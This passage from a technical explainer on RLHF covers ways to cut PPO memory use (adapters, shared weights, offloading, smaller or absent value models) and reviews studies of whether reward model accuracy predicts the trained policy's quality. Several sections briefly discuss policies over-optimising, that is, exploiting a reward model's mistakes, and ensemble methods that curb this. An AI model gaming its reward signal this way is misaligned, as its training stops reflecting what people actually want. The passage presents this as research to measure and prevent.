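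Zhou and colleagues fixed this by releasing the unused blocks after each phase, which cut that run's peak to 5.9 GB. Across the runs where it helped, the fix saved 25% of memory and added about 2% to running time. A ColossalChat run with Llama 2 7B dropped from 56.2 GB to 44.9 GB. The fix didn't help runs with little fragmentation, and some of them reserved slightly more memory.

When answers are long, activations can take more memory than anything else. In *MetroRLHF*, Cui and Cheng trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on sequences of 32,000 tokens. Its weights take only 1.2 GB, but memory use peaked at 72.3 GiB during the update. An 8-billion-parameter model didn't fit on a GPU with 192 GB.

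Their remedy reuses the generation cache. The training code divides the answer into blocks and works backwards from the last one, so it holds the activations of only one block at a time. The cache supplies what each block needs from earlier tokens, and the code passes the gradients for those tokens back to the earlier blocks. With 1,000-token blocks, the small model's memory use peaked at 12.2 GiB, but processing a sequence took 4.8 seconds instead of 2.5. With 4,000-token blocks, it needed 19.5 GiB and 2.8 seconds. The 8-billion-parameter model now fitted in memory, using 37.2 GiB with the smallest blocks.

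The cache is valid only for the weights that produced it. PPO often makes several updates on the same answers, so the code would have to recompute the cache after the first update. Cui and Cheng also tested the method without a value model.

### Why InstructGPT used one reward model for every policy

Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three. The value model also had 6 billion parameters.

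A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for the value model. Using reward and value models of that size would also have greatly increased the compute that PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably across a wide range of learning rates and produced equally strong policies. Using the same reward model for every policy size also made the policies easier to compare.

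By the formula, a 175-billion-parameter policy and its reference model need 3,150 GB. The small reward and value models add 108 GB, or about 3%, whereas 175-billion-parameter versions would have added another 3,150 GB. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy and its reference model need only 23 GB, so the same 108 GB makes up four fifths of the total.

Havrilla and colleagues made a similar choice when they used trlX to train models to summarise Reddit posts. They used their best reward model, built on GPT-J, to train policies with 440 million to 20 billion parameters. People preferred summaries from the 6 and 20 billion parameter PPO policies to those from their starting models more than 70% of the time.

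Neither project shows that a small reward model is always good enough, and later experiments found gains from larger ones, mostly in maths and other reasoning. But InstructGPT shows that a value model much smaller than the policy can work, at least when it is as large as the reward model whose scores it predicts.

### Low-rank adapters and shared layers

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of parameters that PPO trains. The developer freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to W. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 128, B is 4,096 × 128 and A is 128 × 4,096, so together they contain about 1 million numbers, or 6% of the original.

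Each frozen weight takes 2 bytes and each adapter weight takes 16, so training a network takes about 3 bytes per original parameter instead of 16. For a 7-billion-parameter network, that is 21 GB instead of 112 GB. Santacroce and colleagues measured 68 GB per GPU for PPO with rank-128 adapters, compared with an estimated 220 GB for ordinary PPO.

LoRA adapters also let the frozen networks take almost no extra memory. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model and differs from it only by the adapter, so the training code can store the weights once and apply the adapter only when it needs the policy. The value model and the reward model can share weights in the same way if the value model started as a copy of the reward model.

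Suppose the reward model and the value model both have 70 billion parameters. Because the value model starts as a copy of the reward model, they can share one set of weights, which takes 210 GB with its adapter. The 7-billion-parameter policy and its reference model take another 21 GB. The total is 231 GB, less than the 252 GB that ordinary PPO needs when all its networks have 7 billion parameters. The update is still slow and needs a lot of memory for activations, because it has to compute gradients through a 70-billion-parameter network.

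Santacroce and colleagues report that switching adapters off saves about 20% of memory, with no loss of quality compared with ordinary LoRA. Removing one 13 GB network copy from a 68 GB total saves about that much, so removing both frozen copies should save nearly twice as much.

Santacroce and colleagues went further with Hydra-PPO, in which all four networks share one set of weights. They first trained one model with two output layers, one that predicts the next token and one that scores the answer. For PPO, they then added one adapter for the policy and another for the value model. The networks took 15.9 GB per GPU, compared with 53.2 GB with ordinary LoRA. They used the freed memory to process four answers at a time instead of one, which cut the time per answer from 18.8 to 6.5 seconds.

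GPT-4 compared the resulting policies' answers. With Llama 7B, Hydra-PPO's average win rate against the other methods was 55.5%, compared with 50.7% for ordinary LoRA. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Hydra-PPO averaged 52.3% and ordinary LoRA 56.6%, perhaps because a small model has too little capacity for both jobs. When the policy and the value model also shared one adapter, the Llama result fell to 46.5%, worse than without PPO.

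Hydra-PPO makes the reward model the same size as the policy, so it can't help a developer who wants a larger reward model. It also rules out ready-made reward models, because the developer has to train both output layers together on preference pairs.

trlX shares layers between the policy and the reference model without adapters. It freezes the lower layers of the policy, which therefore stay identical to the reference model's and need storing only once. If half of a 7-billion-parameter policy is frozen, the shared half takes 7 GB, the trained half 56 GB, and the reference model's own upper half 7 GB. That makes 70 GB, compared with 126 GB for two separate networks. The value model can use the shared layers too.

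Havrilla and colleagues tested this on a simple sentiment task with models of up to 20 billion parameters. Policies still reached the highest reward with about half of their layers frozen, which cut memory by nearly 50% for the larger ones. Rank-1 adapters, which trained only 0.03% of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, cut memory to a third and also reached the highest reward. Combined with DeepSpeed, a library for training across several GPUs, frozen layers and adapters can cut the memory for GPT-J by up to 75%.

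The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on memory. A sentiment task is much easier than following varied human preferences, and Santacroce and colleagues never ran ordinary PPO for comparison because it required too many resources. Developers who plan to train with adapters should also use adapters when choosing the reward model, since a policy restricted to adapters may exploit a reward model's mistakes less than a fully trained one.

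### Moving the frozen networks out of the way

The remaining memory tricks leave the training unchanged and reduce the space that networks occupy while they are idle.

Quantisation stores a frozen network's weights with fewer bits. A 70-billion-parameter reward model takes 140 GB in 16 bits, 70 GB in 8 bits and about 35 GB in 4 bits. Rounding the weights changes the scores a little, which matters most for pairs of answers with nearly equal scores. The developer can score the validation pairs with both versions, compare their accuracy with McNemar's test, and check whether the score gaps have shifted for longer answers or other important groups. The value model gains little from quantisation during ordinary PPO because the optimiser needs precise weights to update.

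Offloading moves data from the GPU to the computer's main memory. Zhou and colleagues tested it on small OPT and GPT-2 models whose weights they had already split across GPUs. They also released unused memory blocks after each phase. Offloading cut peak GPU memory use from 13.7 to 11.7 GB in DeepSpeed-Chat, and from 16.6 to 11.5 GB for GPT-2 in ColossalChat.

*Efficient Memory Sharing (EMS)*, part of the documentation for the open training framework ChatLearn, describes a more thorough version that loads the networks in turn. After starting each network, the software moves its weights and optimiser data to main memory or deletes what it can rebuild. It then loads each network just before its task and unloads it afterwards. The option is off by default, and developers can switch it on separately for the policy, reference, reward and value models.

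If the networks are loaded one at a time, GPU memory has to hold only the largest one and its activations. The setup with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and a 7-billion-parameter value model then needs about 140 GB of GPU memory instead of 378 GB, though main memory still has to hold nearly everything. Copying the weights adds time to each step. At 25 GB per second, loading the 140 GB reward model takes about 6 seconds over one connection, and less than a second when eight GPUs each load an eighth of it. Frozen weights don't need to be copied back, because the copy in main memory is still correct. Generation took more than 95% of the time in Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs, so a few extra seconds per step is often acceptable.

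The reward model can also run on other machines. It receives a prompt and an answer and returns one number, so very little data crosses the network. A batch of 1,024 answers with 1,000 tokens each comes to about 4 MB. Moving the reward model frees memory on the training GPUs but doesn't reduce the total memory needed, and the reward model's own GPUs sit idle while the policy generates answers. This setup makes most sense when several PPO runs use the same reward model, for example when comparing settings for the KL penalty.

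### Using a smaller value model

The most direct way to save memory is to shrink the value model, since it takes up so much. A poor value model does less harm than a poor reward model. PPO subtracts the value model's prediction from the reward an answer earned. The value model makes this prediction before the policy chooses the next token, so an error shifts the result for every possible next token by the same amount. This makes the updates noisier, but on average it doesn't push the policy in the wrong direction.

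This is exactly true only if the calculation uses the full reward the answer eventually received. Many implementations replace part of that reward with the value model's predictions for later tokens, which reduces noise but lets errors in those predictions bias the update.

Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, tested how small the value model can be, using Qwen3 models and maths problems with checkable answers. A value model with 0.6 billion parameters helped an 8-billion-parameter policy improve, but less than a full-sized value model did. A 1.7-billion-parameter value model could guide the 8-billion-parameter policy but not a 14-billion-parameter one, which needed a 4-billion-parameter value model.

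Two small value models worked better than one, as long as they learned from different data. When Liu and colleagues trained two copies on the same answers, the copies made nearly identical predictions, so averaging them helped little. They then gave each copy half of the answers to every prompt. With this change, and a policy update that skips tokens on which the two value models agree closely, two 1.7-billion-parameter value models successfully guided the 14-billion-parameter policy. Peak memory was 20% lower than with a full-sized value model, and each training step was about 20 seconds faster. A third value model added little.

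*Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the value model more information. Its method, πPPO, samples eight answers to each maths problem and checks which are correct. When the value model assesses one answer, it also gets two of the others as input, preferably one correct and one incorrect. The policy never gets these extra answers as input, so it works as usual after training.

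With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a value model of the same size, πPPO averaged 50.3% on five competition-level maths tests, compared with 43.5% for ordinary PPO. Shrinking the value model by 85%, to 0.6 billion parameters, lowered πPPO's average to 47.8%. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, shrinking the value model by 79%, to 1.7 billion parameters, lowered πPPO's average from 51.6% to 49.9%, still above the 47.9% of ordinary PPO with a full-sized value model.

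Liu and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both used rewards from a rule that checks the answer, so neither group tested a small value model with a large learned reward model. Predicting the score a 70-billion-parameter reward model will give a half-written story may be harder than predicting whether a calculation will come out right. A developer can check how well the value model predicts rewards early in a run by measuring its explained variance, the share of the variation in rewards that it accounts for. Liang and colleagues reported an explained variance of 0.45 for PPO with a full-sized value model and 0.66 for πPPO with the 0.6-billion-parameter one.

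### Training without a value model

Other algorithms drop the value model and instead compare several answers to the same prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the average reward of the whole group and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the reward model gives four answers these scores.

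| Answer | Score | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| B | 0.4 | -0.27 | -0.40 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| D | -0.1 | -0.93 | -1.41 |

The update raises the probability of answers A and C and lowers that of B and D. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, so a good opening in a bad answer also becomes less likely. PPO can credit the opening separately from the rest if its value model's predictions are good enough.

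GRPO's division can magnify small differences between a learned reward model's scores. If the four scores were 0.52, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.49, GRPO would give the best answer a value of 1.63, more than answer A gets in the table, although a gap of 0.03 between two scores is probably noise. RLOO would give it only 0.03. A reward model that ranks close answers badly may therefore do more harm with GRPO than with RLOO.

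Without the value model, the memory formula becomes 18P + 2R. With 7-billion-parameter networks, the total falls from 252 to 140 GB. Using a 70-billion-parameter reward model with the same 7-billion-parameter policy brings it to 266 GB. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes algorithms without a value model as the default for training language models by mid-2026 and lists memory as one reason.

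Liang and colleagues compared several algorithms on the same maths problems and found that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, generated almost twice as many tokens as the others.

| Algorithm | Value model | Average score, 4-billion-parameter policy | Average score, 8-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 45.2 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | None | 46.2 | 49.3 |
| PPO | Same size as the policy | 43.5 | 47.9 |
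| πPPO | Same size as the policy | 50.3 | 51.6 |
| πPPO | 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters | 47.8 | 49.9 |

GRPO matched or slightly beat ordinary PPO while using far less memory. Value models were worth using only when they predicted much better than PPO's usually do. Liu and colleagues found a similar advantage for their paired value models, which beat GRPO by about 3 points with a 14-billion-parameter policy when each answer was used for several updates.

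### Using the memory for several reward models

A developer with spare memory can use it for an ensemble, a group of reward models that all score the same answer. Each member needs 2 bytes per parameter, so five 7-billion-parameter reward models take 70 GB, the same as one 35-billion-parameter reward model. The ensemble needs only one value model, which can start as a copy of any member. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PPO takes 308 GB with the ensemble, compared with 756 GB with a single 35-billion-parameter reward model and a value model of the same size.

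Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles with a method like that of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold reward, and the policy had 1.4 billion parameters. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among labellers. The five reward models in each ensemble had the same base model and training data, and differed only in their random seed.

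They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty that grows with the variance of the scores. If one member wrongly gives an answer a high score, the average still rises, so a policy can exploit the mistake. The lowest score and the variance penalty protect against this by rewarding the policy only for answers that the members agree are good.

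Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold reward of best-of-n sampling by about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. Under PPO, taking the ensemble's lowest score or subtracting the penalty reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. Preventing it with a single reward model took a KL penalty of 0.2, which clearly lowered the gold reward.

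The gains from ensembling added to those from a larger reward model. Under PPO with noisy labels, the policy trained with the variance penalty beat policies trained with a single reward model of the same size in 59% of comparisons at 7 million parameters, 63% at 44 million and 63% at 1.3 billion. Each member of an ensemble was as large as the single models it was compared with, so these figures don't show whether five small reward models beat one that is five times as large. Four or five members were enough, and both gave similar results in most cases.

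Ensembles can also set the strength of the KL penalty. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models from Gemma 2B on the same data with the same settings. The ten gave widely different scores to the same answer about who created Superman. In their version of PPO, the KL penalty for an answer is proportional to the variance of its scores, so the policy can move further towards answers on which the reward models agree. They trained 80 policies from GPT-2 with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO, and the gold reward varied less across the policies trained with their method. Ten such reward models take about 40 GB, which is large compared with a policy as small as GPT-2.

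### The largest reward model that fits

Solving the formula for reward model size gives the largest reward model that fits on a given machine. Suppose a developer has eight GPUs with 80 GB each and sets aside 30% of the 640 GB for activations and caches, leaving 448 GB for the networks. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the limits on reward model size are as follows.

| Setup | Largest reward model, in billions of parameters |
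|---|---|
| PPO, value model as large as the reward model | 18 |
| PPO, 7-billion-parameter value model | 105 |
| PPO, 7-billion-parameter value model, five reward models | 21 each |
| PPO with adapters, value model sharing the reward model's weights | 142 |
| GRPO or RLOO | 161 |

The figures assume that the GPUs split every network between them without duplicating any of it. The limit for adapters is the most optimistic, because updating such a large value model would need far more than 30% of the memory for activations. Long answers lower all five limits. With a 30% reserve, each GPU has 24 GB for activations and caches. Santacroce and colleagues measured about 13 GB of activations for one 800-token sequence with 7-billion-parameter networks. A GPU could therefore process only one such sequence at a time, unless the developer discarded some activations and recomputed them during the update.

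## How well validation accuracy predicts the trained policy

When two reward models differ widely in validation accuracy, the more accurate one usually trains the better policy. A difference of a few points gives little reason to expect this, and in two experiments less accurate reward models trained better policies.

### Ten reward models that take turns as gold

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) combined eight public datasets into 112,400 preference pairs and trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct. They varied the noise in the training data by flipping the labels of a different share of the pairs for each model.

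They then treated each of the ten in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gives 90 pairings of a gold model with a copy. A copy's accuracy is the share of RewardBench pairs on which it prefers the same answer as the gold model.

To measure policy regret, Wen and colleagues trained one policy on the copy and another on the gold model, with the same starting policy and settings. They then calculated

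The ratio is the gain in gold reward from training on the copy divided by the gain from training on the gold model, with both gains measured from the gold reward at the start.

Suppose the starting policy's average gold reward is 1.0, training on the gold model raises it to 3.0, and training on the copy raises it to 2.5. The ratio is 1.5/2.0, or 0.75, so training on the copy achieved three quarters of the gain from training on the gold model, and the regret is 0.25. A negative ratio means training on the copy made the policy worse.

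They tried best-of-n sampling with 1,280 answers per prompt, and PPO without a KL penalty.

| How accuracy relates to the policy's result | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation (closeness to a straight line) | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation (agreement between the two rankings) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall correlation (agreement over pairs of reward models) | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Average reciprocal rank of the most accurate reward model | 0.63 | 0.52 |

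If there are no ties, a Kendall correlation of τ means that the two rankings order a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of pairs the same way. So the more accurate of two reward models gave the better result in about 83% of comparisons with best-of-n sampling and 73% with PPO.

The last row shows how well accuracy identifies the reward model that trains the best policy. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the most accurate of nine copies trains the best policy and 1/2 if it trains the second-best. Choosing a copy at random would average 0.31. The PPO figure of 0.52 is close to the 0.5 that would result if the most accurate copy always trained the second-best policy.

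Wen and colleagues expected best-of-n results to be more predictable than PPO results, because best-of-n only chooses among answers that the starting model already writes. PPO changes the model, which can then write answers unlike those in the validation pairs.

A KL penalty limits this movement, so they repeated PPO with several penalties. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, then fell to 0.63 with 0.10. The reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.40 and then 0.38. With a penalty, accuracy ranked the full set of reward models better but was worse at identifying the best one. The run without a penalty used the same ten reward models as the main experiment but had a Spearman correlation of 0.48 rather than 0.61, so differences of about 0.1 may be variation between PPO runs.

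### The prompts and answers used to measure accuracy

Validation accuracy predicts the policy's performance less well when the validation prompts differ from the prompts used to judge the policy. With best-of-n sampling, the policy's results on code had a correlation of 0.72 with the reward model's accuracy on code and 0.46 with its accuracy on maths.

This pattern did not hold for PPO. Accuracy on maths had a correlation of 0.15 with the policy's results on maths, lower than the 0.31 for accuracy on safety. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence each other during PPO because every update changes the same network. This experiment therefore doesn't support using a reward model's maths accuracy to predict the policy's maths results after PPO.

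They also asked GPT-4o to reword some of the validation prompts or replace them with new ones of the same kind. With best-of-n sampling, rewording had little effect on the correlation. With PPO, the Spearman correlation fell steadily as they changed a larger share of the prompts.

Measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers did not consistently improve the prediction. With answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct, the starting policy, the Spearman correlation was 0.64 for best-of-n and 0.65 for PPO. With RewardBench's original answers, which come from many models, it was 0.75 and 0.61. These results may still be consistent with the large drop in accuracy that Razin and colleagues measured on the policy's answers, because the drop doesn't change which reward model to choose if every candidate drops by a similar amount.

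The quality of the answers in the validation pairs mattered more. Wen and colleagues ranked many answers to each prompt by gold reward and built validation pairs from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy on pairs of a middling answer and a poor one was the best predictor for best-of-n sampling, while accuracy on pairs of a very good answer and a middling one was the best predictor for PPO. PPO pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers, so the reward model has to score those accurately.

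Adding answers to each prompt also improved the prediction. Five answers form ten pairs, and using all ten instead of one raised the Spearman correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are small, but the PPO correlation also varied less over repeated samples of the validation set, with its standard deviation falling from 0.047 to 0.018.

With a fixed number of answers to score, collecting more answers per prompt usually works better than using more prompts. For example, 2,000 answers give 1,000 pairs if each prompt has two answers, but 4,000 pairs if each has five. The advantage shrinks when labels are the main expense, because sorting five answers takes about seven comparisons, while sorting two takes one. With a fixed number of comparisons, adding answers per prompt still helped best-of-n predictions at first, but it made no significant difference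 for PPO.

Expected calibration error, which measures whether score gaps match win rates, had almost no correlation with regret (0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO). These results do not support ranking reward models by calibration.

### Real reward models and ordinary tests

Malik and colleagues compared real reward models rather than ones made to differ by flipping labels. They judged the resulting policies on standard tests of maths, code, general knowledge and other skills.

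In a best-of-n sampling experiment, the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B wrote 16 answers to each test question, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The average test score of the selected answers had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's score on RewardBench 2. Of the benchmark's six sections, the one on factual errors was the best predictor. The maths section was especially good at predicting results on maths and code.

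The PPO runs all started from the same policy and used 17 of the reward models. That policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. For comparison, a version trained with DPO on the preference data used for many of the reward models averaged 60.3.

Reward models with low RewardBench 2 scores produced weaker policies, but policy quality levelled off above a score of about 50. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version. Ivison and colleagues had also found that reward models with very different scores on the original RewardBench produced similarly good policies.

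Two kinds of reward model fell well below this level, however high their accuracy. Some had a different base model from the policy's, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B. Others were trained only on Skywork's preference pairs, while PPO used prompts from the Tulu collection. The mismatch in base model reduced performance the most, and some of the most accurate reward models barely improved the policy. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues lowered the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325.

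Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, using their own base model and prompts, instead of downloading the model itself. Their evidence covers one starting policy and only reward models that use the policy's tokenizer. They also reported each run's best checkpoint, which could hide differences in how quickly the policies over-optimised.

### A high correlation can hide a coin toss

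A correlation describes a whole group of reward models, but a developer usually has to choose between two or three similar ones.

Suppose nine invented reward models have accuracies of 55%, 60% and so on up to 95%. Each extra point of accuracy raises the trained policy's test score by 0.2 points. Everything else about the reward model and the PPO run shifts the score at random, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The nine accuracies have a standard deviation of 12.9 points, so accuracy produces a spread of 0.2 × 12.9, or 2.6 points, in the policies' scores. The correlation between accuracy and policy score is

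2.6/√(2.6² + 2²) ≈ 0.79,

which is similar to the figures from real experiments.

If one reward model has 78% accuracy and another has 80%, the more accurate one trains a policy that scores 0.4 points higher on average. But the difference between the two policies' random shifts has a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.8 points, which is much larger than the expected gain. The 80% model therefore trains the better policy only 56% of the time.

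The same calculation gives the odds for other correlations and accuracy gaps.

| Correlation across the nine models | 80% beats 78% | 80% beats 70% | 95% beats 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 53% | 66% | 95% |
| 0.80 | 56% | 77% | 99.8% |
| 0.95 | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Even if validation accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with the trained policy's quality, a developer choosing between two reward models 2 points apart in accuracy would pick the one that trains the worse policy more than a third of the time. The actual error rate is higher, because an accuracy measured on 1,000 pairs is itself uncertain by about 2.5 points.

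The correlation also depends on the range of accuracies. If the nine models ran from 75% to 85%, with the same effect per point of accuracy and the same random shifts, the correlation would be 0.31 instead of 0.79. Two teams could therefore report very different correlations for the same relationship just because one of them included some low-accuracy reward models.

Wen and colleagues probably ran into this themselves. In a further experiment with best-of-n sampling, they trained ten reward models on growing portions of the training data, from the first tenth to all of it. Accuracy predicted the results much less well than in another experiment, where the reward models came from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They suggest that the ten models were too similar.

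### Benchmarks built to predict the policy

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tried to build a benchmark, PPE, whose scores would predict what people think of the trained policy. One part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The other contains 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check, each with 32 answers from a single model.

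Frick and colleagues chose nine high-scoring reward models from RewardBench, with between 7 and 340 billion parameters. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they built a preference dataset by marking its highest-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred and a randomly chosen lower-ranked answer as rejected. They trained a copy of Llama on each dataset with DPO, put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, and collected 12,190 votes.

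| Reward model that labelled the training pairs | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| None (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 |

Each score has an interval of about ±10 points. The best policy scored 44 points above the worst, which means that people would prefer it in about 56% of comparisons between the two. Training with four of the nine reward models, including the largest, gave no improvement over the untrained policy.

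Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the policies' Arena scores, and PPE reached a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with those scores. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with Arena scores. However, the nine reward models came from the top of RewardBench, so their scores on it differed little, and such a narrow range makes even the sign of a correlation unreliable.

The 0.77 correlation is also uncertain. With only nine reward models, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues calculated 12 metrics in 12 domains and looked for those that best matched the nine outcomes, so some of the agreement is probably luck.

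They found that a reward model's weakest category predicted the trained policy better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. This is more believable because it has a plausible explanation. A policy may exploit a reward model's weakness on one kind of prompt even if the reward model does well on others.

The results also suggest that the base model matters less than in Malik and colleagues' experiment. InternLM2-7B was built on a different pretrained model from the policy, but it trained a better policy than Skywork's Llama 3.1 reward model did. The difference between the experiments may come from the training method. With DPO, each reward model labelled a fixed set of pairs once, so the policy had little chance to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

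Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, worked on maths, where an answer is simply right or wrong. They took 14 open reward models and first measured how far each one over-optimises. For each of 500 problems, a policy wrote 1,024 answers, and the reward model picked its favourite from samples of different sizes. This gave one curve for the reward model's scores and another for the gold reward, here the share of correct answers. They defined the degree of over-optimisation as

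γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the gold curve).

γ would be 0 if the reward model's curve matched the gold curve, and 0.5 if it were always 1.5 times as high. γ predicted the results of PPO well, with an r² (the squared Pearson correlation) above 0.7. But measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for validation sets that would predict it with less scoring.

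The study compared 16 designs. Here are six of them, with a 7-billion-parameter maths model as the policy. When a prompt has several wrong answers, the reward model counts as correct only if it scores the right answer above all of them.

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.03 |
| The person's answer, rewritten in steps by GPT-4o | One, from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.18 |
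| The rewritten answer | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| The rewritten answer | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.21 |
| The rewritten answer | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The first row describes the design of RewardBench's maths pairs. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, because people skip steps they do in their heads, so length alone can distinguish the two kinds of solution. The fourth row shows that rewriting an answer in different styles is no substitute for having different answers, because three versions of one answer contain the same mistake.

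The benchmark design that best predicted the results of PPO training had an r² of more than 0.83 with them. The design that best predicted γ had an r² of almost 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with the PPO results. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend γ as a tool for designing benchmarks, not as the target. With only 14 reward models, though, the difference between 0.83 and 0.74 could easily be due to chance.

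A third benchmark, from *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), tests whether a reward model can recognise what a particular user wants. It has 2,830 pairs in which both answers are good in general, but only one meets the user's criteria. Ma, Gao and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with six reward models, using PPO without a KL penalty, and also tried best-of-16 sampling. A larger Qwen2.5 model with access to the user's criteria scored the answers.

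| Reward model | Average accuracy | Policy's score after PPO | Rank by accuracy | Rank after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.333 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.142 | 2 | 4 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.165 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.093 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.077 | 5 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.329 | 6 | 2 |

The policy scored 0.136 before training, so two of the six reward models made it worse. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.37 for PPO and 0.26 for best-of-n. Ma and colleagues call this a strong correlation because older personalised benchmarks had lower ones, at most 0.14 for PPO. But neither correlation is significant at the 5% level, which requires about 0.89 with six reward models.

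The result also depends mostly on one model. The smallest InternLM2 model had by far the lowest accuracy but trained the second-best policy. Without it, the Spearman correlation for PPO rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Ma and colleagues measured each accuracy on at least 767 pairs per domain, but this precision doesn't make up for having so few reward models.

### Less accurate reward models that trained better policies

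Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones, train the best policies. If this held in general, developers should stop training reward models early.

The experiment was small. Chen and colleagues trained three T5 policies, with roughly 60 to 770 million parameters, on 3,853 questions from one dataset of long answers to ambiguous factual questions. The reward models were checkpoints of Longformer, a small model for long texts, from different points in training, and each judged a single quality of an answer.

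| Quality | Accuracy of the reward models tested | Accuracy of the gold model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

The last column is the main weakness. The gold models that scored the trained policies were about as accurate as the best reward models in the test, and they were wrong on 22% to 30% of their own test examples, so a policy that improved could easily have received a lower score.

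Each result also comes from one random seed. Suppose ten reward models are equally good for training policies, and a researcher trains one policy with each. The most accurate reward model will produce the best-looking policy only one time in ten. The other nine times, a less accurate reward model will come first, which will look like a paradox. Chen and colleagues searched for the best result over both reward model accuracy and the number of policy training steps, which makes it more likely that chance produced that result.

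The proposed explanation for why a less accurate reward model can produce a better policy differs for each quality measured. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the one that produced the best policy gave higher and more variable rewards for relevance, higher and less variable rewards for factuality, and lower but more variable rewards for completeness. The effect may be real for these small models, but the evidence doesn't justify choosing a less accurate reward model on purpose.

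Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar reversal with larger models and a more careful analysis. They used judges, which are language models that read two answers and name the better one, instead of reward models that give a score. An answer-only judge names the better answer immediately, while a thinking judge writes out its reasoning first.

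The task was to write short stories. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, with the story that got more votes treated as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, then trained on its verdicts. At every size, thinking judges matched the gold judge's verdicts more often than answer-only judges did.

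The policies learned through online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the small judge chose one, and the update made the chosen story more likely. Raychev and colleagues had the gold judge compare stories from different points in training and converted the results into Elo ratings, where a 126-point lead means winning about 67% of comparisons.

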